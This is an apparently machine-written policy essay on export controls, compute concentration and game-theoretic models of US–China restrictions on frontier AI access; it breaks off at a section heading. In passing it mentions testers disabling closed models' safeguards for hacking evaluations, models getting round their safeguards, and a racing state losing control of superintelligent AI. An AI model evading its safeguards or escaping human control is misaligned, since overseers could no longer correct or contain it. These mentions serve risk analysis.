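# Coordination failures among states over access to frontier AI systems

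## What is access to frontier AI, and what counts as a coordination failure?

Governments increasingly decide who abroad may buy advanced AI chips, rent computing power, download AI models or use the strongest ones. Each decision can make sense for the government that makes it, but together these decisions can leave every government worse off than it needed to be.

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini run on such models, and Chinese firms such as Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek build models not far behind them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls the United States and China producer states because they host the leading developers. Every other state is to some degree a dependent state, which relies on a producer for models or computing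 power. This division fits models better than hardware, since Taiwan is a dependent state but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

### Four layers of access

Access means any way a state or its firms can obtain frontier capability, whether through chips, rented computing power, model weights or a hosted model. A government that blocks one of these routes may leave the others open.

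Chips are the specialised processors that train and run models. Nvidia's make up over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power by Stanford HAI's count, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest and Huawei a small but growing share. A state that owns its chips can keep using them even if a supplier's government stops further shipments. Copying a leading chip is very hard because it takes a factory that can match TSMC's, and smuggling one is easier. Smuggling is a form of diversion, the passing of a controlled item or capability from a permitted user to a forbidden one.

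A firm that cannot buy chips can rent computing power remotely from a data centre, perhaps on another continent. The data centre's owner can end access when the contract allows or the law requires it, so renting is less secure than owning chips, although the tenant keeps any model it has already trained. For years US law largely left such rentals unrestricted. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, that providing computational capacity fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. As late as April 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI described Chinese customers' use of cloud computing abroad as generally permitted. A US rule of November 2026 then required licences for much of it.

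Model weights are the numbers that training produces. A model can have trillions of them, stored in a set of files, and anyone who has the files has the model. A developer can keep control of the weights by storing them on its own servers, unless someone steals them. If it publishes them, the model is called open-weight, and the developer permanently loses control because anyone can keep a copy and share it at almost no cost. A government can forbid future releases but cannot recall weights that have already been published.

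Open weights are a limited form of access. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which the company presented in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, so a state that downloads it still has to own or rent a great many chips to run it. The state also gets a less capable model than those at the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American government testers set K3 to exploit 41 recent flaws in a piece of browser software. K3 achieved the most severe kind of break-in on none of them, while the most capable closed models averaged 20. The gap was narrower in a simulated attack on a company network, where K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Both tests cover only hacking. The testers had also switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the results show the most those models can do and are weak evidence of what an ordinary customer gets.

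Most users don't have a model's weights. They send requests to the developer's servers through a website or programming interface and receive answers. They keep only the answers, and the developer can cut off their access at once. A government with power over the developer can also cut them off. A US directive of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models, which ended access for customers around the world. In general, the less a user has to build to get access, the faster someone else can take it away. Open weights are an exception because they are cheap to obtain but impossible to withdraw.

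At each layer, a company directly controls access. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that private corporations, more than states, increasingly control access to computing power and frontier models. States can influence access by giving those companies orders, but very few states are in a position to do so.

### Who has the computing power

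Researchers count AI computing power in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that since 2022 about 72 per cent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself.

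Ownership is even more concentrated. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, while Chinese companies together held just over 5 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of all the computing power in China. Including them would raise the Chinese share to 7 or 8 per cent, but the smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the corrected share is uncertain.

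Woodward and Rogoyski give a higher figure for the two producers together, about 90 per cent, but their figure covers the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, while Epoch AI's covers AI chips in general. By either measure, the rest of the world has less than a fifth of the total. According to the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2026), all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than one Amazon-Anthropic cluster at New Carlisle, Indiana.

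Frontier developers own little of the computing infrastructure they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents from Google and Amazon. Both firms differ from a renter in Jakarta or Munich because they answer to the same government as their providers.

### How an export control works

An export control is a legal requirement to get government permission before goods, software or technology pass to a foreign party. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists what the American rules cover: everything located in the United States, items of US origin wherever they are, and certain foreign-made items that contain American components or derive from American technology. The last category lets the US government control a chip that a Taiwanese factory made for a Malaysian buyer. The regulations don't cover published information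 and software, which helps explain why open weights are awkward to control. The first US control on model weights, written in January 2025, applied only to closed weights, and the government dropped the rule before the main obligations took effect.

An exporter does not need a licence just because an item is covered. For many items, a published list sets the licence requirement by type of item and destination. Under an end-use rule, the requirement depends on how the item will be used. For example, under one BIS rule, exporters need a licence for any covered item, however ordinary, if they know that a military-intelligence body in China, Russia or one of several other countries will use it.

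The same regulation allows BIS to inform a single company by letter that particular exports carry an unacceptable risk and now need a licence. The June 2026 directive was one of these "is-informed" letters. Companies may read other BIS letters, such as warnings about a suspicious customer, as suggestions, though ignoring them carries some risk later. But Crowell & Moring's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024) explains that the recipient of an is-informed letter must obtain the authorisation it describes. BIS can therefore act against one firm without first publishing a rule for all.

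BIS reviews a license application by considering the item, the end use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. The outcome also depends heavily on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, which applies under the military-intelligence rule, BIS starts from a refusal, whereas case-by-case review gives the applicant a real chance. A government can therefore loosen a control without removing anything from the list. The US did this in January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for sales to China.

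Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". For example, a California laboratory that shows controlled designs to its own Canadian engineer has legally exported them to Canada. A licence requirement for "any foreign person" therefore applies even to releases within the developer's own offices.

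A newer question is whether a foreigner's use of a hosted model is an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS held that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, calls the contrary position of June 2026 novel and notes that Congress was still considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access.

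### Two neighbours and a ditch

The discussion below uses terms from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a game, each player chooses from a set of strategies. Each combination of the players' strategies gives every player a payoff, a number representing how much that player values the outcome, counting everything the player cares about.

Take two neighbours, Ana and Ben, with wet cellars. A ditch along their boundary would drain both. Each can dig half of it or stay indoors. Digging half costs the digger 4 in effort, and the whole ditch is worth 6 to each household. Suppose to begin with that half a ditch drains nothing. The payoffs are then as follows, Ana's first:

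| | Ben digs | Ben does not dig |
|---|---|---|
| Ana digs | 2, 2 | −4, 0 |
| Ana does not dig | 0, −4 | 0, 0 |

A best reply is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other does. If Ben digs, Ana's best reply is to dig, which gives her 2 instead of 0. If he stays in, her best reply is to stay in too, which gives her 0 instead of −4. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. This game has two, one where both dig and one where neither does. Moving from neither digging to both digging would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. But both may still stay in, because whoever digs first risks losing 4. Ana should dig only if she thinks the chance that Ben will dig is above two in three. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each player wants to cooperate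 if the other does and hold back otherwise.

Suppose instead that half a ditch drains half the water and is worth 3 to each household, whoever dug it. The effort and the value of the finished ditch stay the same.

| | Ben digs | Ben does not dig |
|---|---|---|
| Ana digs | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Ana does not dig | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Ben digs, Ana gets 3 by staying indoors and 2 by digging. If he doesn't, she gets 0 by staying indoors and −1 by digging. She does better indoors either way, and Ben faces the same payoffs. This is a prisoner's dilemma because the only equilibrium is for neither to dig, although both would prefer that they both dig.

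Either set of payoffs can leave the neighbours with wet cellars and no ditch, so an observer can't tell from the outcome which one they face, and the remedy depends on which it is. With the first set, a believable promise to dig is enough, because neither neighbour gains by breaking it once the other digs. With the second, each gains 1 by breaking it, so they need either a contract with a penalty above 1 or the expectation of dealing with each other for long enough that losing help later outweighs the gain from shirking now.

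### When a restriction is a failure

A coordination failure is an outcome that governments reach because each decides alone, and that every government involved would trade for another feasible one. Some economists reserve the term for the assurance game, where the players end up in the worse of two equilibria. Here it also covers the prisoner's dilemma, because governments that restrict each other's access to AI could be in either game.

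"Feasible" rules out agreements that nobody could check or enforce. Wilkinson and colleagues hold that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights, and that the United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. If they are right, some of the alternatives that would leave both countries better off are not feasible. They also hold that both powers put national advantage ahead of cooperation, but this does not establish whether both would prefer some other outcome to the present one.

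The words "every government" matter just as much. If one side gains on balance from a restriction, the restriction reflects a conflict of interest, however badly it hurts the other side. If Ben's cellar had always been dry, he would have had no reason to dig, and Ana's wet cellar would have been her bad luck. The balance has to include how others respond. Suppose a ban on chip sales costs American exporters billions of dollars. The ban has still served its purpose if Washington judges the security gain to be worth more than that. But if China's response cancels the security gain, and both governments would prefer to return to open trade but neither will move first, the same ban is part of a coordination failure.

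## Why would two rivals restrict each other if both lose?

Suppose that two rival states, A and B, each decide whether to open their chips, computing power and models to the other or to restrict access. Opening gives the other side a benefit, b, and costs the state that opens an amount c. Let b be 5 and c be 3. The numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real ones. A's payoff comes first:

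| | B opens | B restricts |
|---|---|---|
| A opens | 2, 2 | −3, 5 |
| A restricts | 5, −3 | 0, 0 |

If B opens, A gets 2 by opening and 5 by restricting. If B restricts, A gets −3 by opening and 0 by restricting. Opening leaves A 3 worse off either way, and the benefit goes to B. So A restricts no matter what it expects B to do, B does the same, and both get 0 when they could have had 2 each by opening.

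The two rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each is better off restricting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. This can happen even if neither government is hostile or mistaken, and even if both regret it. A promise that nothing enforces wouldn't help, though the prospect of later retaliation might.

### Three other games

Small changes to the payoffs produce quite different games. Each row below gives one state's payoffs, and the other state's are the same.

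| Game | Change to the model | Both open | Restrict alone | Open alone | Both restrict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | none | 2 | 5 | −3 | 0 |
| Deadlock | b = 3, c = 5 | −2 | 3 | −5 | 0 |
| Assurance game | each gains 4 more if both open | 6 | 5 | −3 | 0 |
| Chicken | each loses 4 if both restrict | 2 | 5 | −3 | −4 |

In deadlock, a state loses more by opening than the other gains, so c is larger than b. Both states restrict, but this is not a coordination failure, because both would be worse off if they both opened.

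The assurance game arises if joint openness brings an extra gain larger than c. For instance, two countries might be able to stop a kind of cyberattack only if both share what they know about it. A state that expects its rival to open now gets 6 by opening and 5 by restricting, so it opens. If it expects its rival to restrict, it restricts too. With these numbers, it should open only if it thinks the chance of its rival opening is above 75% (c divided by the extra gain).

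The game is Chicken if mutual restriction brings a shared loss larger than c, such as a military crisis. If its rival is certain to restrict, a state does better to open and lose 3 than to restrict and lose 4. But each state would rather the other be the one to open. In each of the two stable outcomes, one state opens and the other restricts. They end up with mutual restriction only if both wait too long for the other to open.

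### What the costs and benefits are

The benefit b is what a country's firms and public bodies gain from the other country's technology. Some of it comes from ordinary trade, as when a hospital group or car maker uses a better model than it could find at home. Scientists can also build on foreign methods and weights. Anyone allowed to use a strong model can improve their cyber defences by finding software flaws before attackers do. The benefit also includes safety knowledge, such as one laboratory's discovery of how a model gets round its safeguards.

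The cost c is the harm that access might do to the state that grants it. The rival's armed forces may use the chips or the models. Its spies may use their access to copy a model or plan break-ins. Its developers may catch up and end a lead the first state values.

Here c is these harms minus the revenue from sales. If chip sales to China were worth more to the United States than the harm they did, c would be negative, and the United States would do best to sell no matter what China did. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay against the American controls, puts the cost of the disruption to Nvidia, Intel, the Dutch toolmaker ASML and other firms at hundreds of billions of dollars. Even if that rough figure is right, it has to be weighed against a harm to security that nobody can measure in dollars.

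Both b and c also vary by item. A government loses little by telling a rival how a model's safeguards failed, and may even gain if an accident in the rival's laboratory could do harm everywhere. It could lose much more by selling the rival a hundred thousand leading chips. Two governments could therefore have good reason to exchange safety findings while stuck in a prisoner's dilemma, or in deadlock, over chips.

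### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

So far each state has cared only about its own payoff. States that may one day fight each other also care who gains more. The model can include this by subtracting r times the rival's payoff from each state's own, where r is the weight on relative gains. At r = 0 a state ignores the rival's gains, and at r = 1 it minds them as much as it values its own. The original prisoner's dilemma then changes as follows:

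| r | Both open | Restrict alone | Open alone | Both restrict | Gain from restricting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6.5 | −5.5 | 0 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | −7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 | −8 | 0 | 8 |

Joint openness is worth 2(1 − r) to each state, so both prefer it to mutual restriction until r reaches 1, when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss and cooperation can no longer benefit both. But openness becomes much harder to sustain well before then. The gain from restricting is c + rb, which rises from 3 to 8 as r goes from 0 to 1, so the penalty needed to deter a state from breaking an agreement rises too.

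This result depends on the two sides gaining equally. If joint openness gave A 2 and B 4, A would value it at 2 − 4r and would no longer want it once r passed one half. A state that leads in AI may well expect its rival to gain more from openness than it would itself.

In the early 1990s, political scientists argued over how much relative gains matter. Realists held that states often fail to cooperate because they fear a rival will gain more. Neoliberal institutionalists thought that states mostly pursue their own gains and can cooperate more often than realists allow. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, granted that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states. But he argued that they matter much less if the underlying game is not a prisoner's dilemma, and less still with more than two competitors. The intuition for the second point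 is that a state which refuses a good bargain to hold back one rival falls behind all the others.

Snidal's point about other games appears to have a limit. In the assurance game above, a state that opens to an open rival raises its own payoff by 1 and the rival's by 9. If r is more than one ninth, the state restricts instead, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If the extra gain from joint openness is 20 instead of 4, this happens only when r passes 0.68. An assurance game can therefore withstand concern for relative gains, but only if the states gain a lot from opening together.

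Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced r, the concern for relative gains, to the constraints that states face. Both camps had instead assumed that states prefer either relative or absolute gains, and derived behaviour from that preference. On Powell's view, r is high when a rival can turn today's gain into a threat tomorrow, and it can fall if something makes that harder. In the case of AI, the US government would then mind Chinese gains from a medical model less than Chinese gains from a model that finds ways to hack into American power stations.

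Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated one another in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco, the realist, objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. He found Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other reasons for states to care about relative gains. Snidal replied with a further proof that his result about larger numbers of states did not need the assumptions Grieco disliked.

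That result gives little reason for optimism here, because computing power for frontier systems is so concentrated in the United States and China that the situation is close to the two-state case, where Snidal and the realists agree. The two countries' hostility matters too. The Open University's *China and the USA* notes that even many realists expect relative gains to weigh heavily only against a powerful and antagonistic rival, and less with states that seem less threatening. The US government could therefore have a high r towards China and a low one towards Japan.

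### Which game are the United States and China playing?

Most of the formal work on this question models a race to build more powerful AI, and its conclusions only partly apply to access. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) sets out when such a race is a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, two countries each choose a careful or a fast route to AI that could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The fast route makes a country more likely to arrive first, but adds a risk of catastrophe for both.

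Suppose, for illustration, that arriving first is worth 100 more than arriving second, and that going fast against a careful rival raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 per cent. Going fast is then worth 20. If the harm each country expects from the added risk is less than 20, both go fast whatever the other does. If it is more, each prefers to be careful as long as the other is. Abraham and colleagues leave open which case holds, saying it depends on how both governments judge the risks and rewards. In their model, though, the shared danger comes from speed. Refusing to sell a rival chips doesn't necessarily add to that danger, so their way out of the prisoner's dilemma may not apply to access.

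Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue more firmly in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race would be an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. People who want the United States to race assume that the first state with superintelligence (AI far beyond humans at nearly every mental task) would have a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if so, a rival has reason to attack the project before it is finished. They add that a state in a hurry may lose control of the system, and that if it keeps control, the few people who command the system could overthrow democracy at home. They conclude that each state should prefer that nobody builds superintelligence.

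In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, mutual racing 1, racing alone 2 and restraint alone 0. (The printed table gives these payoffs only if the column player's number comes first. Read the usual way, it would make restraint best whatever the rival did.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This threshold is very low because the example assumes a payoff of 10 for mutual restraint. Cooperation here also means that neither side builds superintelligence, and governments might enforce such a deal by controlling chips, so someone could accept the whole argument and still favour restricting access.

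Babic and Wong (2026) apply the stag hunt more broadly, to policy, governance and trade in AI. In their account, the stag is partly trade that benefits both countries and partly avoiding dangerous mistakes, such as a spiral of escalation after one side overestimates the threat from the other. They name real gains from cooperation, but an assurance game requires these gains to exceed what a state could get by restricting alone, which they do not show.

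An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest for a powerful military technology, because if both countries get the technology at about the same time, neither gains relative to the other. The argument is weaker if one side is well ahead. The United States is ahead in both computing power and models, so it would be giving up a lead by agreeing to a truce.

The disagreement persists partly because a verbal description seldom fits only one game. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to match 604 AI risks involving several actors to six standard games, and each risk fitted about three games on average. They told the model to be inclusive, so that average may be too high. The difficulty remains, though, because both rivals can lose in chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game.

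### The case for restricting China

People who favour restriction can accept the model and argue that c is much larger than 3. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that democracies should seek a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one, partly by blocking or delaying their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The democracies would use the lead to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported them. He hoped that even their worst adversaries would eventually be better off accepting that offer than continuing to compete. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and so has a commercial interest in the policy, though that does not show the argument is wrong.

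The argument is strongest on the size of the possible loss. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Katzke and Futerman quote, compares the military advantage from superintelligence to that from nuclear weapons. If he might be right, even a remote risk of such a loss matters. A 2 per cent chance of a loss worth 300 adds 6 to c. If b is 5, that alone makes c greater than b and turns the prisoner's dilemma into deadlock.

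The United States may also gain little from opening access, because American companies can already use the open-weight models that Chinese firms publish, whether or not the United States sells chips to China.

The US government couldn't easily give Chinese hospitals access to frontier AI while denying it to the Chinese army. The Cairo Review objects that China's leading AI developers are civilian firms with little or no connection to the military. But a civilian firm can't guarantee who will use its model later. Katzke and Futerman, who oppose an AI race, concede that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to work because military and civilian uses are almost impossible to tell apart.

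If all this is right, the United States is better off when both restrict than when both open. The situation is deadlock only if China is too. Suppose American openness leaves the United States 5 points worse off and China 5 points better off, while Chinese openness leaves China 1 point worse off and the United States 2 points better off. If both opened, China would be 4 points better off than if both restricted, and the United States would be 3 points worse off. China would want an agreement to open and the United States would refuse, because their interests conflict and not because they failed to coordinate.

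The case for restriction depends on the military advantage being decisive. Katzke and Futerman show that AI would have to improve in a sudden leap, because other states could keep pace with gradual progress, and would have to defeat a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The case also depends on restriction working. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, is among those who consider the chip controls a success, according to Fortune's *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*.

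A state that expects to become permanently inferior may also act before that happens. The Cairo Review warns that either government might attack the other's data centres if it thought the other was about to win, and that China might move against Taiwan, where TSMC is based. If the expected loss from such a crisis is larger than c, the game is chicken, and Amodei's strategy amounts to a bet that China will give way.

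### Mistaking one game for another

Two states that would both prefer joint openness can still end up restricting each other, because governments act on what they believe the payoffs are, and those beliefs can be wrong. In the assurance game, joint openness is worth 6 to each state and restricting alone is worth 5. If American officials think the extra gain from joint openness is 2 when it is 4, they expect joint openness to be worth only 4, so they restrict access no matter what China does.

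American leaders can also judge their own payoffs correctly and be wrong about China's. Suppose they see a 30 per cent chance that China's leaders want only to overtake the United States and will restrict regardless, and a 70 per cent chance that China will open. Opening is then worth 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 3, or 3.3, on average, while restricting is worth 0.7 × 5, or 3.5. They therefore restrict, even though they think China will probably open.

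China's leaders, who wanted to open, expect this and restrict too. American officials then see what they would have seen if the 30 per cent possibility had been true, so they grow more suspicious, and the same happens in Beijing. According to the Cairo Review, the perception that the other side is ahead may be more dangerous than the actual balance, especially when the two governments don't talk to each other and closed developers work closely with them.

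Better information can get two states out of this trap, but not out of a real prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues argue that the United States and China would need ways to share information and check each other's commitments, even if both came to see the risks as larger than the rewards. Katzke and Futerman add that the checks need not be perfect. In the example, American officials would open if their confidence in China rose from 70 per cent to just above 75. But if China's leaders intended to restrict regardless, the United States would lose 3 by opening, and better information would only confirm the suspicion.

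## Do export controls hold a rival back?

In the games so far, both states choose once, at the same time. A real export control stays in force for years, and the rival reacts to it. When foreign chips are scarce, the rival gains more from making its own, from smuggling and from finding methods that need less computing power. A control can therefore weaken a rival this year but make it more self-sufficient in five years.

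### A game with two moves

In a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, one player moves first and the other responds. The leader chooses its move by working out how the follower would respond to each option. Here the leader is the state that controls chip exports, and it chooses how strict to be. The follower is its rival, which chooses how much to smuggle and whether to build a chip industry. Yoon, Oh and colleagues study this kind of response in *Export Controls and Strategic Adaptation in Global Supply Chains* (2026). The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

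Suppose the rival would import 100 units of computing power in each of two periods, now and later, if nobody stopped it. The leader blocks s of those units. The rival smuggles e units back in at a cost of e²/100, so each extra unit costs more than the last as the easy routes fill up. The remaining shortfall of s − e units does the rival harm of (s − e)²/200, which grows faster than the shortfall because the rival gives up its least valuable uses first.

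The rival smuggles until the cost of one more unit equals the harm that unit prevents. If the leader blocks s units and the rival smuggles e of them, this happens when e/50 = (s − e)/100, or e = s/3, so the rival recovers a third of what the leader blocks. The cost of smuggling and the harm from the remaining shortfall add up to s²/300, so doubling the amount blocked quadruples the rival's total loss.

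The rival can also spend 12 now on a chip industry that will replace up to 90 blocked units in the later period. This is worthwhile if the loss it would otherwise suffer later, s²/300, is more than 12, meaning s is above 60.

| Units blocked | Smuggled now | Shortfall now | Does the rival build? | Shortfall later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 20 | no | 20 |
| 60 | 20 | 40 | no | 40 |
| 90 | 30 | 60 | yes | 0 |
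| 100 | 33 | 67 | yes | 7 |

If the leader cares equally about both periods, it does best to block 60 units, and the rival then loses 80 units over the two periods. If the leader blocks only 30, the rival loses 40, because the leader sells chips it could safely have withheld. Under a total ban the rival loses about 73, less than when 60 are blocked, because the ban makes it worthwhile for the rival to build a domestic industry.

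In this model, the total ban becomes the best option once a unit of shortfall now is worth more than 1.25 units later. Someone who thinks the next two or three years will decide the contest, as Amodei's argument for a temporary lead suggests, can therefore accept the model and still want the strictest possible control.

The case for restraint also depends on whether the rival would have built the industry anyway. If so, the leader gains nothing from restraint and should again block everything. China set up a national investment fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the American controls, so some of its spending did not depend on them. The controls may still have made Chinese firms more willing to buy the domestic industry's products.

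A leader can also make the industry more expensive to build by withholding chipmaking machines. If that raises the cost from 12 to 27, the rival builds only when the leader blocks more than 90 units. The leader can then block 90 and keep the rival 60 units short in both periods. Controls on chips and on chipmaking equipment therefore work better together than either does alone. Like a factory, more efficient methods take effort at first and remain useful after a control ends, but they are harder to stop because engineers don't need imported machines to invent them.

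Whether the rival builds its own industry depends on how strict it expects the control to be later. If it expects a steady control that blocks 50 units, it would lose 8.3 in the later period, so it does not build. Now suppose it thinks the leader is equally likely to impose no control or a total ban. The leader still blocks 50 units on average, but the rival's expected loss rises to 16.7, because a total ban causes more than twice the loss of blocking half the units. With its own industry the rival would lose only about 12.2, so it builds. A government that keeps changing its controls can therefore provoke investment that a steady policy of the same average strictness would not.

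### From the first controls to the H200

The US export controls of October 2022 prohibited selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI and restricted the machines and software needed to make such chips, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). The controls left out consumer products such as gaming chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security later said it wanted to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to manufacture those critical for military advantage.

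Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market. In October 2023 BIS tightened the limits with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and Nvidia designed another weaker chip, the H20. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) predicted that this cycle would continue because China's video game market, worth about $33 billion in 2023, gives chipmakers a reason to build chips just below any threshold, and AI companies can use those chips too.

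Under the 2023 controls, an exporter also needed a licence to send an advanced chip to a third country if the chip was "for an entity" headquartered in China. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs writes in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* that the December package aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry. In the model's terms, BIS was making that industry more expensive to build.

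The US government then tightened its controls and later relaxed them. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites an estimate that the restrictions would reduce Nvidia's sales by $8 billion in one quarter. By July the government had said it would grant the licences. In January 2026 it opened the way for sales of the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's processing performance by BIS's measure.

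The January rule attached conditions to these sales. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the amount that American customers receive, according to the Federal Register (2026). An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own remote users. The applicant must also certify that the sale will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. At the same time, the government raised tariffs on chips in the same performance class, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

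The cap makes this a control on China's relative position. For every two H200s that go to American customers, one can go to China, so Chinese purchases can grow as long as American purchases grow faster. But the cap applies to each product separately and does not limit the total computing power that China buys.

In May 2025 BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. The rule had absorbed part of the 2023 control on Chinese companies abroad, so exporters could not tell whether the older control still applied. BIS later confirmed that it did, according to Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*. A Chinese firm planning a data centre in these years had good reason to want a supplier that the US government could not cut off, even in months when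 it could buy American chips.

### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links these imports to data centres that sell computing power to customers in China. A new rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on 19 November 2026. It is meant to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions, according to the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

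Supplying advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States requires a licence if the data centre gives certain customers access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832. It therefore takes 758 H100s, or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s, to cross the threshold.

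These numbers are small compared with the world's total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. If 758 H100s ran for a year at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, they would perform just under 10²⁵ operations. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A university group or a small company can work below the threshold, but a frontier developer needs far more compute.

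The rule leaves most of the enforcement to companies. A company selling chips to a data centre must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't say, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt. The duty continues after delivery, because a data centre that starts renting to Chinese firms above the threshold needs a licence for chips it already has. One that was doing so before the rule has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule is not a ban, because BIS will decide each licence application on its merits.

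The rule leaves some routes open. It does not cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips in them have not been exported. It also exempts computing power used only to recommend products or content, if the exporter reports the arrangement. The threshold counts the computing power provided by one data centre, or by several that work as a single system. A Chinese developer that trained one model across ten sites would probably link them and so exceed the threshold. If it instead rented 700 chips from each of ten unconnected companies and ran a separate copy of a finished model on each set, it might stay below the threshold. Ansari cites this kind of splitting as a general weakness of customer checks.

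BIS also claims that part of the restriction is not new, because the 2023 phrase "for an entity" always covered a Chinese company that used more than half of a foreign data centre's computing power, even remotely. It has invited companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Many of them will be surprised, given BIS's earlier advice on rentals. WilmerHale adds that BIS had asked Congress for a law on remote access, which suggests that it doubted its existing powers. If a court shared that doubt, the rule's limits on rental services would be at greater risk than its limits on chip shipments.

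A separate provision covers Chinese companies that design their own chips and have them made abroad. It gives factories fewer ways to show that an advanced chip falls outside the controls, and requires a licence when the designer is not recognised under the rules.

### Five countries and the Emirates

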